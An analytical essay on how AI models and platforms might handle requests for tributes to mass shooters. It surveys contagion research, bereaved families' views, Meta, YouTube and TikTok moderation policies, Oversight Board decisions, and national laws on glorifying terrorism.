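If attacks are contagious, news coverage is the obvious possible cause, and two groups of researchers have tested it directly. Jetter and Walker (2022), in *News coverage and mass shootings in the US*, counted reports of shootings on ABC's evening news. More shootings also cause more coverage, so simply comparing the two would be misleading. They therefore looked at periods when the programme covered natural disasters around the world instead of shootings. An earthquake abroad shouldn't affect whether an American attacks anyone, so if fewer shootings follow, the missing coverage is a plausible reason.

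Fewer did follow. The working-paper version of *News coverage and mass shootings in the US*, which used data from January 2013 to June 2016, estimated that the effect of coverage lasted four to ten days. According to The Trace, the published version found an effect lasting up to a month. Jetter and Walker also found that mass shootings were more likely after anniversaries of the deadliest attacks. Both fans and news organisations mark those anniversaries, so the finding can't separate the effect of tributes from that of news coverage.

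In 2021, Fox and four co-authors found no such effect. They measured coverage in more than a dozen newspapers, on several television programmes and by the Associated Press, and separated public mass shootings from other kinds. Public shootings caused a surge of coverage, especially in the first three days, but the surge did not lead to more shootings. The Trace notes that restricting the data to public shootings left them with a smaller sample. In a review of this research, Diouane and Silver call the support for short-term contagion "mixed".

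Neither group measured fan tributes. *What have we learned from the time trend of mass shootings* links online news coverage to later shootings, but it couldn't isolate the influence of social networks. Even a firm finding about news would show little about tributes, because news reports may reach millions of people, most of whom are horrified, while tributes usually reach far fewer people but are made by someone who approves of the killer, and fans can keep sharing them for years.

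Statistics are unlikely to show soon whether tributes lead to attacks. Diouane and Silver fitted a self-exciting model to 200 public mass shootings between 1966 and 2024 to see whether an attacker's survival or death affected later attackers. They estimated that each attack whose perpetrator survived triggered 0.34 attacks in which the perpetrator died at the scene, but the interval was wide, from 0.09 to 0.80. Attacks linked to the True Crime Community are far too few for this kind of analysis.

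The evidence about tributes comes mainly from observing the fandom and studying individual cases. ISD argues that the community offers attackers a guaranteed audience, whatever the average fan wants, because members analyse everything a killer did and add him to their favourites. In the week after the 2025 attack in Minneapolis, its analysts gave police information about six people linked to the community who seemed to be planning violence. Later police statements indicated that at least two of the threats were imminent. The timing fits ISD's argument, but the heavy news coverage of the attack that week may also have influenced these people.

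A tribute could help cause an attack by making violence attractive to someone who had not considered it. It could also show someone who already wants to attack that people will celebrate him afterwards. ISD's argument relies mostly on the second effect. If that is how tributes do harm, a single poem to a gunman who died in 1999 would do harm mainly by adding a little to the wider practice of celebrating attackers.

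The attacks in Madison and Nashville show why it is hard to tell whether tributes lead to attacks. The Nashville attacker apparently encouraged the Madison attacker before she had killed anyone, so his interest in violence came before her fame. His video about her showed his own admiration and, in hindsight, was a warning sign. Other people's celebration of her may have shown him how fans would remember him, but he might have attacked without it.

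The best evidence that media can prompt imitation concerns suicide. Mohiyeddini cites a meta-analysis in which suicides rose by about 13% in the month or two after reports of a celebrity's suicide, and suicides by the same method rose further. Reports about people who coped with a crisis were associated with decreases in suicide. Suicide is relevant to mass shootings because 40.5% of the people who carried them out in the United States between 2000 and 2019 killed themselves or tried to, according to *Seasonality of Mass Shooting Events and Deaths by Suicide*. But these studies also examined news reports rather than admiring poems. They suggest that a detailed account of a method may be more dangerous than a birthday greeting to an attacker.

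### Three objections

A teenager who is already thinking about attacking a school has a reason to look for people who admire school attackers, so the fandom would contain a disproportionate number of future attackers even if it influenced none of them. Mohiyeddini makes this point about vulnerable people and media in general, and proposes a stricter test in which investigators look for something specific that appeared in a person's writing, searches or plans after they saw the material and that their earlier state of mind doesn't explain.

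Some attackers linked to the True Crime Community might pass that test for the form of their attacks. A pose or an inscription copied from a recent killer can't have come from an interest that was fully formed before that killer became known. It is much harder to show that the fandom caused an attack that would not otherwise have happened. But influence over form can still lead to more deaths if it persuades someone who was already going to attack to choose a school or try to beat an earlier death toll.

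Attackers are also very rare among fans, so nearly every tribute reaches only people who will never attack. But tributes seen by many people could still lead to an attack if they raise each viewer's chance of violence even slightly.

Finally, fan communities may help to prevent attacks. Some members discourage violence, and someone reported the Perry attacker's chatroom. Researchers can also report public posts, as ISD did after the Minneapolis attack. ISD adds that banned fans often regroup, on the same platform or another, and that individuals can still turn violent after a ban. These are mainly reasons not to shut communities down. A model that refuses to write a poem doesn't separate the user from friends or stop anyone from watching for threats.

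Tributes may still make attacks more likely. This is plausible enough to justify some caution, especially about works that suggest future attackers will be admired, but too uncertain to justify telling a 14-year-old that her tribute poem will get somebody killed.

### The debate over naming attackers

Concern that attackers seek fame led to a campaign against naming them well before people began asking chatbots for tributes. Groups such as No Notoriety and Don't Name Them ask news organisations to keep attackers' names and pictures out of their coverage as far as possible. Max Schachter, whose 14-year-old son Alex was killed at Parkland, won't print the name of his son's killer or any other attacker in his newsletter for Safe Schools for Alex, because he believes they want notoriety.

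There is also a case for naming attackers. Reporters investigating how an attacker got a gun, or which people ignored warnings about him, need to identify him to the people they interview, and readers need to be able to check what the reporters publish. Saying nothing about an attacker also allows rumours to spread, like the one about the Trench Coat Mafia.

*Mass Shootings in America Are Spreading Like a Disease* (Route Fifty, 2017) describes a compromise proposed by Mother Jones, which is to use the attacker's name sparingly, limit head shots and never publish a photograph that makes the attacker look impressive. The article also cautions against treating the 2015 contagion study as conclusive, since researchers don't agree even on how to define a mass shooting. Still, many outlets were concentrating on the victims by 2022, according to the National Center for Health Research.

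ISD still advises leaving out perpetrators' names but expects little from it, because fans already know the names and much else. Its analysts pay more attention to the story journalists tell. Fans prefer killers they can relate to, particularly when someone else seems to be at fault, so an account of a lonely, bullied boy who finally struck back can appeal to them. Calling him a sadistic monster doesn't solve the problem, because fans can admire that figure too.

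This is awkward for the student and the novelist, who may have good reasons to write about an attacker's loneliness. An accurate account can mention it without blaming his victims, and can add that many lonely teenagers hurt nobody. Leaving out his name would help much less, because the birthday poem could use a nickname that fans recognise, and the student can hardly write a history of the attack without saying who carried it out.

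### Survivors and bereaved families

One argument against tributes is that they hurt victims' families, whether or not they inspire imitation. After a 14-year-old opened fire at a high school in Georgia in 2024, investigators found a wall of his bedroom covered with photographs of mass shooters. One photograph showed the man who murdered Alex Schachter. "They built a fandom out of the worst day of my life," Alex's father wrote.

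His distress would be just as real if the photographs had contributed nothing to the attack in Georgia. It is also much better established than any effect of tributes on later killers, because he has described it himself. A tribute to the Parkland attacker presents a man famous only for the murders as someone to adore, and it usually leaves out the victims. A poem that excuses the Columbine gunmen because athletes bullied them can also leave a dead student's parents defending their child against an accusation of bullying.

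A poem that one teenager reads in private and deletes can't hurt a victim's family unless they learn of it. It arguably still wrongs the dead, but that is a less pressing reason to refuse than harm to a living person. But parents who learned that a popular chatbot would write love poems to their child's murderer on request might be distressed without ever seeing one. Schachter, too, is troubled to know that his son's killer has fans.

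Bereaved families do not all want the same thing. Schachter refuses to name attackers, while the memorial website for Daniel Mauser discusses the Columbine gunmen to correct mistakes about them. A company that promised to follow families' wishes would have to choose between them when they conflict.

Ruling out every work that hurts the bereaved would also rule out some serious fiction. A novel narrated by one of the Columbine gunmen could cause more pain than a birthday poem, because far more people would read it and it might depict a victim's last moments. Even the student's essay could include facts that a bereaved parent would rather not see in print. Schachter doesn't argue that such pain is enough to rule out a work, and he distinguishes the fandom from podcasts and documentaries that examine the cases, the justice system and the victims.

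The families' pain is a strong reason to refuse the birthday poem, because the poem has no purpose without its affection for the killer. For the novelist, it is mainly a reason to take care. The novelist can spare the families by inventing the victims, keeping real people's deaths off the page or giving the dead as much attention as the gunman, and still write about how someone comes to commit a massacre. A chapter that named a real murdered student and portrayed him as a bully who deserved to die would be much harder to defend.

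## How social media platforms define praise of an attacker

Platforms that restrict tributes to killers have to tell their moderators how to recognise a tribute. Meta explains this in its *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals* policy, which covers Facebook and Instagram and is more detailed on this point than TikTok's or YouTube's rules. Meta has also had to defend the policy in public several times, so a good deal is known about the company's reasons for it and the mistakes it has made.

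### Which attacks Meta's policy covers

The policy applies to attacks that Meta has put on an internal list. Users may not praise these designated events or their perpetrators. Meta's term for a designated event is "violating violent event", which its *Footage of Terrorist Attack in Moscow Bundle* (2024) defines as an intentional or attempted act of severe violence against civilians, outside war, by anyone other than a state. Terrorist attacks, hate crimes, serial murders and multiple-victim violence can all qualify.

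Meta counts an attack as multiple-victim violence if it causes at least three deaths or serious injuries in one incident, even if the attacker has no ideology. Three casualties may not be enough for designation, because Meta says it also weighs the "totality of the circumstances". Once Meta designates an attack, it treats the perpetrator as a Tier 1 individual, in the same category as the leaders of terrorist organisations.

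Columbine easily meets Meta's three-casualty threshold, but it's unclear whether the Nashville and Evergreen attacks do. Each had two victims, so it reaches three casualties only if the attacker's death counts, which the policy doesn't specify. Meta's general definition includes attempts, but its wording on attempted multiple-victim violence also refers to three casualties. Meta may still have listed either attack for another reason, but users can't check because it keeps the list secret.

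### Glorification and unclear references

Under Meta's definition, a post glorifies a designated attack or attacker if it does any of these things:

- It claims that the violence had a moral, political, logical or other justification that makes it acceptable or reasonable. Meta's example is "Hitler did nothing wrong."
- It describes or celebrates the violence as an achievement.
- It expresses a wish to be the perpetrator, or to belong to the organisation responsible.

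A poem arguing that the Columbine gunmen were right to punish their bullies would clearly be glorification, but one that only wished a gunman a happy birthday would not, because it doesn't defend the murders, call them an achievement, or express a wish to be him.

Meta can still remove the birthday poem, because its policy for designated events also covers "unclear or contextless references". These include unclear humour, pictures without captions, and positive references that don't glorify the violence. The poem counts as "unclear" under the last category, even though the writer's affection is obvious. Moderators therefore don't have to decide whether someone who celebrates a killer also admires his killings.

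Meta still allows users to report news about a designated attack, discuss it neutrally or condemn it. Its examples include a timeline of the 2022 supermarket shooting in Buffalo and a remark that the man who carried out the 2011 attacks in Norway shows how complex radicalisation can be. Neutral discussion covers facts, questions and commentary that express no positive judgement of the attacker, and condemnation includes mockery. Meta also makes a separate exception for satire that imitates praise in order to mock or criticise it, but applies this exception only when it has additional information or context.

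The policy has no exception for fiction. A novelist who posted a chapter narrated by a Columbine gunman would be publishing a justification of mass murder, and the policy's wording would allow it only if a moderator read the chapter as satire or condemnation.

Meta requires users to make their intentions clear when they post about a designated attacker, and its default is to remove the post if a moderator can't tell why it was made. The same default therefore applies to a photograph uploaded without comment, whether a historian or an admirer posted it.

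### From "praise" to "glorification"

Until the end of 2023, Meta banned "praise" of designated people and events. Its broad definition covered speaking positively about an attacker, crediting him with an achievement, justifying his cause or siding with him ideologically. One of Meta's examples was a post that called Islamic State's fighters brave.

On 29 December 2023, Meta replaced its ban on praise with bans on glorification and unclear references. It explained in its *Dangerous Organizations and Individuals (DOI) Policy Update* (2024) that people had told it the definition of praise was "too broad". In an internal memo obtained by The Intercept, Meta acknowledged that the "catch-all" approach had also led it to remove social and political discussion and had caused problems with enforcement.

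The memo distinguished mentioning a banned person or group from glorifying them. Mentions could stay up if they fit one of 11 categories, such as elections, peace agreements, disaster relief, human rights, news and satire. However, the post had to state the permitted context explicitly, and the memo put "the onus" on the user to prove that it qualified.

This change helped people who need to discuss an armed group that runs in elections or governs where they live, but it made much less difference to admirers of school shooters. Meta used to classify calling a killer adorable as praise, and now classifies it as a positive reference, which it may still remove.

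Critics doubted that "glorification" would be easier to apply than "praise". Ángel Díaz, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told The Intercept that it was just as vague. Meta's internal examples support his view. One was a hypothetical post arguing that the September 11 attacks would not have happened without American aggression abroad. Meta classed it as glorification, although many people would call it analysis, and a historian could make the same argument while condemning the attacks.

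### The Oversight Board on "shaheed"

In February 2023, Meta asked the Oversight Board, which it had set up to review its moderation decisions, about "shaheed", an Arabic word usually translated as "martyr". Meta removed every post it found that used the word for a person it had designated as dangerous, with no exception for news, neutral discussion or condemnation. The company thought the word probably led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

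The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, a March 2024 advisory opinion, describes the many other meanings of "shaheed". People use it for those who die in wars, accidents or natural disasters, and some families use it as a name. New Zealand's government used the plural for the people murdered in the Christchurch mosques. Under its rule, Meta would remove a post complaining about potholes in a road named after a designated "shaheed".

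The Board concluded that the ban restricted far too much speech. It found no research showing that using the word causes violence, although a desire for martyrdom had been linked to violent acts in individual cases. After the Hamas attacks of October 2023, it commissioned a study of more than 12,000 public posts containing the word, and only two supported Hamas. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers couldn't see posts that Meta had already taken down. But Meta told the Board that it had seen no change in how people used the word during the conflict.

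The majority advised Meta to remove such posts only when they broke another rule or contained one of three signs of violence: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention to carry or use one, or a reference to a designated event. Even then, a news report or a condemnation could stay up. A minority disagreed. Some wanted to keep the ban because terrorist organisations use the word to glorify killers, which may help them recruit. Others thought the lack of good data on harm was a reason for caution.

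Meta tested the Board's approach on a sample of real posts and reported in *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)* (2024) that the three signs caught the most potentially harmful posts without restricting too much speech. In July 2024, Meta committed to adopting the Board's main recommendations in full.

The Board warned against automatically applying its conclusions to "martyr", which has a narrower range of meanings in English. The same caution seems right for "saint" in far-right saint veneration, because someone who calls a racist murderer a saint is very unlikely to mean that he died in an accident. But a model or moderator that reacted to the word alone would also block a historian explaining why the Nashville attacker called the Madison attacker a saint.

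### Footage of the Moscow attack

On 22 March 2024, gunmen killed at least 143 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue in Moscow. An affiliate of Islamic State claimed responsibility. Meta designated the attack the same day, then removed three Facebook posts about it.

Two of the posts contained video of the gunmen shooting people at close range. One user asked what was happening in Russia and offered prayers, and the other wrote that terrorism had no place in the world. The third post combined a still image of the attack with a video of the burning building. In the caption, the user expressed support for the Russian people and reported that Ukraine had denied involvement. Meta's software removed the two videos because they matched a video the company had already banned. A human moderator removed the third post, and the user could not post for 30 days.

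None of these users had praised anyone, but they had broken a separate rule against showing visible victims at the moment of a designated attack, which applied whatever the caption said. Meta also bans the attacker's own footage, whatever the caption. Meta argued that fast removal limits copycat attacks, denies attackers propaganda and protects the dignity of victims who did not agree to appear.

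In *Footage of Moscow Terrorist Attack* (2024), the Oversight Board agreed that all three posts broke the rule but overturned Meta's decisions to remove them. The majority saw no clear risk that the posts would radicalise anyone. They also gave weight to Russia's lack of press freedom, since state media had shown the footage to millions of people alongside claims that Ukraine was partly to blame. The victims were visible but hard to identify. The Board ordered Meta to restore the posts behind warning screens and recommended a general exception for similar footage shared to report, condemn or raise awareness of an attack.

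A minority of the Board would have kept the posts down. They accepted that the footage was unlikely to incite violence, but thought that the privacy and dignity of the victims and their families mattered more. In their view, people could have challenged the Russian government's account without showing anyone's death.

Meta agreed to restore the three posts but did not immediately accept the general exception. In January 2025 it raised the concern that other people could reuse bystanders' footage to glorify an attack, and it promised an update in 2026. The concern is reasonable, since people already make fan edits from pictures of killers. The Board acknowledged the risk but thought Meta could look for such reuse without removing every copy. Meta's public policy still contained the ban in October 2026.

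### TikTok and YouTube

Meta's, YouTube's and TikTok's rules all cover a school shooter who had no political cause, though in different ways. Some rules on extremism would not cover such an attacker.

YouTube's *Violent extremist or criminal organizations policy* mainly covers organisations, but it also bans content that "glorifies or promotes violent tragedies, such as school shootings". This wording doesn't require an ideology or a minimum number of casualties, so it would cover the Evergreen attack. YouTube also bans video game content made or modified to glorify a violent event or its perpetrators.

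YouTube is less clear about affection for the killer himself. Its ban on praising or memorialising well-known terrorists, extremists and criminals applies only to posts meant to encourage further violence, which most teenage fans don't intend. Yet its list of banned content includes songs and memorials celebrating terrorist leaders, with no mention of encouragement. To break the rules, a song about a school shooter would probably have to glorify the shooting, and YouTube doesn't define "glorifies".

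Unlike Meta, YouTube may make exceptions for artistic work, as well as for educational, documentary and scientific material. It tells people who post about terrorism or crime for these purposes to explain the context in the video or audio itself. A film-maker therefore has a better argument on YouTube than the novelist has on Facebook, although YouTube says the exceptions do not permit praise of violent organisations.

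TikTok named mass murderers and serial killers in its *Community Guidelines* as early as 2020. TikTok (2024) banned "individuals who cause serial or mass violence" from the platform and forbade others to promote them. Users who posted even apparently neutral content, such as a quotation from a hateful person, had to make clear that they did not mean to promote its source. TikTok has since rewritten its guidelines, and its *Community Guidelines* (2026) took effect on 24 September. A TikTok summary written after the 2024 version still bars people from promoting "those responsible for mass violence".

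| Platform | How it covers killers without an ideology | What users may not do | Posts with unclear intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Designates attacks, including those with three or more casualties | Glorify, support or represent the attack or attacker | Removes them by default |
| YouTube | Bans glorifying violent tragedies | Glorify or promote the attack | States no default |
| TikTok | Names people responsible for mass violence | Promote or support the attacker | Required users to make their intent clear in the 2024 version |

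### Four difficult posts

Meta would remove a portrait of a Columbine gunman posted without a caption if it had designated the attack. The Oversight Board gives a photograph without commentary as an example of a violation. TikTok's 2024 wording suggests that it would also remove the portrait. YouTube would have a weaker case for removal, because a face alone doesn't obviously glorify a shooting. Meta's approach removes many fan portraits, but it also removes newspaper photographs that readers share without explaining why.

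Whether a joke is acceptable depends largely on its target. Meta's policy allows users to make fun of the killer, because mockery is a form of condemnation. A clip of him dancing to a pop song could be mocking or affectionate, so a moderator could treat it as unclear humour and remove it. TikTok would have to decide whether the clip promotes him, and YouTube whether it glorifies the attack, and both would need some sense of why people are laughing.

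The third post is a fond photograph of a killer's pet hamster. If the caption names him and says how sweet he was with animals, Meta can remove the post as a positive reference. Without a caption, fans of the Sandy Hook attacker may recognise the reference, but almost everyone else would see an ordinary pet photo. A moderator would need to know the fandom or look at the rest of the account. YouTube's ban on glorifying violent tragedies fits even the captioned version poorly, because the post doesn't mention a tragedy.

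Meta bans describing violence as an achievement, so a careless moderator might remove any post saying that an attacker achieved his aim. The Centre for Law and Democracy, a human rights organisation, objects to this part of the definition in its July 2024 submission, *Facebook*. It argues that attacks often are achievements from the perpetrator's point of view and that people should be free to say so. A criminologist might write that an attacker wanted fame and that the news coverage gave it to him. That seems neutral because it expresses no approval, whereas "He did what he set out to do, legend" is praise. Meta's categories can separate these two posts, but "he got what he wanted", posted without explanation, could be either, and Meta would probably remove it.

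### The free-expression objection and Meta's reply

The Centre for Law and Democracy also objects to Meta's policy as a whole. It considers the ban on unclear references "clearly overbroad" and cites a 2015 declaration by international free-expression monitors that advised against using vague terms such as "glorifying" in rules about terrorism. It accepts that a platform can restrict more speech than a state can, including some promotional speech that incites nobody. But it wants Meta to remove a post only if what the post says is closely connected to a risk of harm.

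This test would protect most fan tributes, because the evidence that tributes lead to attacks is too uncertain to establish a close connection for any one poem. It would also protect the criminologist and the historian with the uncaptioned photograph. A supporter of Meta's policy could also cite harm to bereaved families, though Meta doesn't use its stated concern for victims' dignity to justify removing an affectionate portrait of the killer. That concern mainly relates to images of attacks on the victims.

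Critics also object to the secrecy of Meta's list, because people can't reliably follow a rule about designated attackers without knowing whom Meta has designated. The Intercept published a leaked copy of the list in 2021 and found that most of the people and groups under the strictest restrictions were Muslim, Arab or South Asian. After the "shaheed" opinion, the digital-rights group SMEX criticised Meta for still refusing to disclose the list. Meta also makes mistakes applying the policy. Its *Press Release By The Oromo Liberation Front* (2026) acknowledges that the company wrongly removed two posts about an Ethiopian political party recovering its headquarters.

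Meta's defence is partly practical. It told the Oversight Board that publishing the list could make enforcement less effective and endanger employees, and some organisations have sued after learning they were on it. It declined even to publish the number of entries, saying that totals could mislead people without the full list. Meta also says that moderators can't reliably judge context across so many posts. In its reply on "shaheed", it described a post that used the word beside a photograph of a designated man holding a weapon, and asked how a moderator could tell whether this was neutral discussion.

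The practical argument is a good case for clear rules, but it doesn't show that removal should always be the default. The "shaheed" case is evidence against always removing by default, since Meta found in its own test that it could allow more uses of the word and still catch the most harmful posts. For school shooters, the default probably blocks fewer legitimate posts, because few people need to post an unexplained portrait of one. It blocks more where a designated group is part of ordinary politics.

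### What a model cannot borrow

A model could apply Meta's three categories of glorification with little change. For example, it could refuse to write that a massacre was justified but still explain why the killer thought it was. Meta's rule on unclear intent is much less suited to a model.

When Meta removes an unexplained photograph, the user can post it again with a sentence of explanation that everyone who sees the photograph can read. Most people who ask an AI model for something don't say why they want it, so a model that refused whenever the purpose was unclear would turn away quiz-writers, students and people who are just curious. The model could ask for a reason, but people who later saw what it produced would not see the answer.

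A model also usually lacks the user's history and may have only the request itself, such as one for a hamster in a particular pose. By contrast, TikTok's 2024 guidelines allowed the company to consider even what suspected violent actors had done elsewhere.

Platforms can also control who sees a post. The Oversight Board was willing to restore the Moscow footage partly because Meta could put it behind a warning screen, hide it from users under 18 and stop recommending it to people who didn't follow the account. An AI company can restrict what its younger users request, but it can't put a warning screen on a picture that someone has downloaded and posted elsewhere.

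Meta found two of the Moscow videos by matching them to a copy it had already reviewed. This works for footage that people share repeatedly, but an AI model produces a new portrait each time, so there may be no earlier copy to match.

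## When the law treats praise of an attack as a crime

Most criminal laws on praising attacks require something besides praise, because a court can imprison the speaker. Meta, by contrast, can remove an affectionate poem about a killer without showing that anyone might act on it. In the UK, praise is a crime only if readers could infer that they should copy the attack. European Union law requires a danger that someone will commit a terrorist offence. The United States protects nearly all praise unless the speaker is trying to bring about an imminent crime and is likely to succeed. French law requires less than any of these.

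### Emulation in existing circumstances

Section 1 of the UK's *Terrorism Act 2006* makes it an offence to encourage terrorism. Jonathan Hall, a barrister, has reviewed the country's terrorism laws since 2019 in an official post, and he sets out the elements of the offence in the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Explanation of offence* (2026). A prosecutor has to prove that:

- the defendant published a statement, which can be a picture or a sound;
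- the audience consisted of members of the public;
- a reasonable person would be likely to understand the statement as encouraging some of them, directly or indirectly, to commit, prepare or instigate terrorism;
- the defendant intended this or was reckless about it, meaning that he knew of the risk and unreasonably took it.

Glorification is one form of indirect encouragement. The Act defines it to include any praise or celebration, but members of the public must also be able to infer that the statement glorifies the conduct as something they should emulate "in existing circumstances".

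Hall gives the example of someone who circulates a picture of the Christchurch attacker online and calls him a "hero". In a channel that venerates attackers as saints, readers would have little doubt that they were supposed to copy him. A birthday poem about the same man's childhood is much harder to prosecute, because the Act covers glorifying terrorist acts and the poem mentions none. The court must consider the whole statement and how the defendant published it, so whether the poem is criminal might depend on which social media account it appears on.

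Until April 2019, the test was how the people who received a statement would be likely to understand it. The test is now how a reasonable person would understand it, so a prosecutor no longer has to show how an audience of 14-year-olds, for example, understood a post. Whether the statement encouraged anyone is also irrelevant. Human Rights Watch objected to this, and argued that letting prosecutors prove recklessness instead of intent leaves speakers unsure what they may say.

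A defendant accused only of recklessness can avoid conviction by showing that the statement did not express his views or have his endorsement, and that this was clear when he published it. The defence might protect a novelist whose narrator admires a terrorist. Hall knows of no reported case in which anyone has used it.

The government has commissioned Hall to review section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2006. In his call for information, he says the main obstacle to using it online is that it covers only public statements (Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, 2026). Twenty years after Parliament passed the Act, he still needs to ask for evidence that glorification leads to attacks or hurts victims, and for evidence that the offence has discouraged lawful speech.

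### Danger, risk and imminence

The EU's 2017 directive on terrorism requires member states to make public provocation a crime. Article 5 defines this as distributing a message to the public with intent to incite a terrorist offence, if the message advocates such offences and thereby causes a danger that someone may commit one. The message can advocate them indirectly, for example by glorifying terrorist acts. The directive's offence is narrower than the British one because recklessness is not enough and there has to be a danger. Under the directive's recitals, which guide interpretation, courts should consider who is addressing whom, the context, and how serious and credible the danger is.

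Member states can punish more than the directive requires, and France does. Article 421-2-5 of its criminal code covers direct provocation to terrorism and, separately, public *apologie* of terrorist acts, which roughly means defending or praising them. Parliament moved the offence there from press law in November 2014, according to a Justice Ministry answer to the Assemblée nationale. The article does not mention imitation or danger. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-706 QPC du 18 mai 2018* (2018) upheld it, finding the law clear enough because *apologie* means inciting people to judge a terrorist act or its perpetrator favourably.

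The man who brought that challenge, a former member of the armed group Action Directe, had said in a radio interview that the men behind the 2015 Paris attacks were courageous, while saying that he opposed their ideas. In *Rouillan v. France* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights accepted his conviction but found that his 18-month prison sentence, ten months of it suspended, violated his freedom of expression. In December 2025, France's highest criminal court returned to the question of how judges should check that a sentence is proportionate after such a finding, in a decision discussed in Toullier-Desgrippes (2026), *Le contrôle de proportionnalité de la peine dans le cadre d’un réexamen*.

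In January 2026, French deputies were considering a bill to widen the article to cover, among others, people who play down terrorist acts. According to an Assemblée nationale amendment, the Conseil d'État, which advises on draft laws, had said that *apologie* already covered these people. Another amendment, *Amendement N° CL32* (Rousseau, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2026), would have returned the offence to press law, but it failed.

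Article 578 of Spain's penal code, in its 2015 wording, punishes anyone who publicly glorifies or justifies terrorist offences or the people who took part in them. It also punishes acts that humiliate victims or their relatives. This second part addresses the harm that Max Schachter describes, but only for victims of terrorism. The article doesn't require the speech to create any danger, but in 2016 the Constitutional Court held that a conviction for glorification is compatible with free expression only if the speech incites hatred or violence, at least indirectly, and puts people or their rights at risk.

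Australia's classification law applies to works rather than speakers. Under section 9A of the Classification (Publications, Films and Computer Games) Act 1995, officials must refuse to classify a work that directly praises a terrorist act if there is a risk that the praise might lead someone to commit one. Nobody may then sell the work or show it publicly. Officials must consider the risk to people of any age and with any mental impairment, so they have to think about a susceptible teenager as well as the reasonable adult of British law. The section exempts a work that depicts or describes a terrorist act if the depiction or description could reasonably be considered merely part of public discussion or debate, or entertainment or satire. This would protect most films about attacks, but it protects a fan edit less, because the exemption covers depicting or describing an act and does not mention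 praising it.

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the leading American case, the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had told a filmed rally that his movement might have to take revenge on the government. The Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating violence or lawbreaking only if the advocacy is directed to producing "imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. A poem that calls the Christchurch attacker a saint and hopes that others will follow him someday is therefore lawful. Asking a particular person to commit a particular murder is solicitation, a crime that the First Amendment doesn't protect. In September 2024, American prosecutors charged the alleged leaders of Terrorgram, a far-right online group, with offenses that included soliciting murder and hate crimes. Hall (2026) notes in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* that the group's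 publications had also called past attackers saints.

| Law | What it requires besides praise | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| UK, section 1 | The public could infer that it should emulate the conduct now | 15 years in prison |
| EU, article 5 | Intent to incite, and a danger of a terrorist offence | Set by each member state |
| France, article 421-2-5 | Nothing beyond making the praise public | 5 years in prison, or 7 if online |
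| Spain, article 578 | A risk to people or their rights, added by the Constitutional Court | 3 years in prison |
| Australia, section 9A | A risk that the praise leads someone to act | Ban on selling or showing the work |
| US, *Brandenburg* | Intent to produce imminent crime, and a likelihood of it | Depends on the statute |

### A cartoon of the September 11 attacks

On 11 September 2001, the French cartoonist Denis Leroy drew the attack on the World Trade Center for *Ekaitza*, a small Basque weekly. His caption adapted an advertising slogan: "We have all dreamt of it... Hamas did it." The paper published the cartoon two days later. Its next issue printed readers' reactions and a reply from Leroy, who said he had wanted to show the decline of American power and had not thought about people's grief.

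A court in Bayonne convicted him of complicity in *apologie* of terrorism, then an offence under press law, and fined him €1,500. After losing his appeals, he took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, arguing that he had expressed a political opinion through satire.

In *Leroy v. France* (2008), the court found that Leroy's conviction did not violate his freedom of expression. It accepted that the cartoon was political speech, but found that the drawing and caption together went beyond criticism of the United States and glorified its violent destruction. It read the "we" in the caption as solidarity with the people he took to be the attackers, and found that he was approving violence against thousands of civilians while rescue workers were still looking for them. The court also gave weight to the Basque region's own political violence, the reactions the cartoon had provoked, and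 the modest fine.

The caption clearly decided the case. Without it, the cartoon would have been one more picture of the burning towers that newspapers printed that week. The court gave little weight to Leroy's explanation because readers couldn't find it in the cartoon. That is a reasonable way to judge a published work, and it would also work for an AI model deciding what to write, since a user who wants a caption has to ask for it.

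The finding of danger is less convincing, because indignant letters to a weekly are evidence that people were offended, not that anyone was moved to attack. A court applying *Brandenburg* would almost certainly have protected the cartoon.

### Six tweets by a Spanish singer

César Strawberry is the stage name of the singer of Def Con Dos, a Spanish band known for black humour. Between November 2013 and January 2014, he posted six tweets that mentioned the Basque separatist group ETA or the far-left group GRAPO. He wrote that one politician's "fascism" made him nostalgic for GRAPO, joked about giving the king a bomb in a cake, and imagined a video-game fight between two survivors of ETA's attacks.

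Spain's National Court acquitted him in 2016, noting that he had spoken against violence and that there was no evidence he wanted to promote it. In January 2017 the Supreme Court reversed the acquittal and sentenced him to a year in prison. It reasoned that his ironic purpose was irrelevant because the offence required only that he understood what his words meant and chose to publish them.

In February 2020 the Constitutional Court annulled the conviction, with one judge dissenting. It held that a court must weigh a speaker's freedom of expression before deciding that he has committed the offence, by examining his intention, his public persona, the context and the likely effect of the message. The Supreme Court had not done this, because it treated his purpose as irrelevant. Under the ruling, a comedian who used the same jokes to urge attacks could still be convicted.

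Leroy and Strawberry both said that they were provoking people for political reasons, but two differences between their cases may help explain the different outcomes. Leroy's judges had considered the context and found that it made the cartoon worse, whereas the Supreme Court judges in Strawberry's case had set it aside. Leroy's cartoon also appeared two days after the murders, while Strawberry's first tweet came two years after ETA announced the end of its armed campaign in 2011.

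### Old assassinations and contested causes

One of Strawberry's tweets alluded to Luis Carrero Blanco, Spain's prime minister under Franco, whom ETA killed with a bomb in 1973. Another Twitter user, Cassandra Vera, received a one-year sentence in 2017 for jokes about the same killing. The Supreme Court acquitted her in 2018, partly because the killing had happened 44 years earlier and was now a historical event. It added that people had been telling such jokes for decades.

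Even a serious tribute can be lawful. In 2008 the Basque politician Tasio Erkizia spoke at a ceremony for an ETA leader who had been murdered thirty years earlier, and a Spanish court sentenced him to a year in prison. In *Erkizia Almandoz v. Spain* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Spain had violated his freedom of expression, because his speech had not incited violence, even indirectly.

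The British test doesn't mention how old an attack is, but its reference to existing circumstances has a similar effect. Belgrade has a statue of Gavrilo Princip, who assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. A poet who called him a liberator would be celebrating a political murder, but few readers would infer that they should assassinate an archduke today. The Act also covers praise for conduct that illustrates the kind of thing people should emulate, so a poem that praised Princip and ended by wondering who would deal with today's rulers could meet the test.

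An attack's age is only a rough guide to the danger it still poses. Hardly anyone wants to repeat the killing of Carrero Blanco, but the Columbine gunmen still have imitators 27 years after their deaths. A model that treated every old attack as harmless history would misjudge Columbine, the attack its users ask about most.

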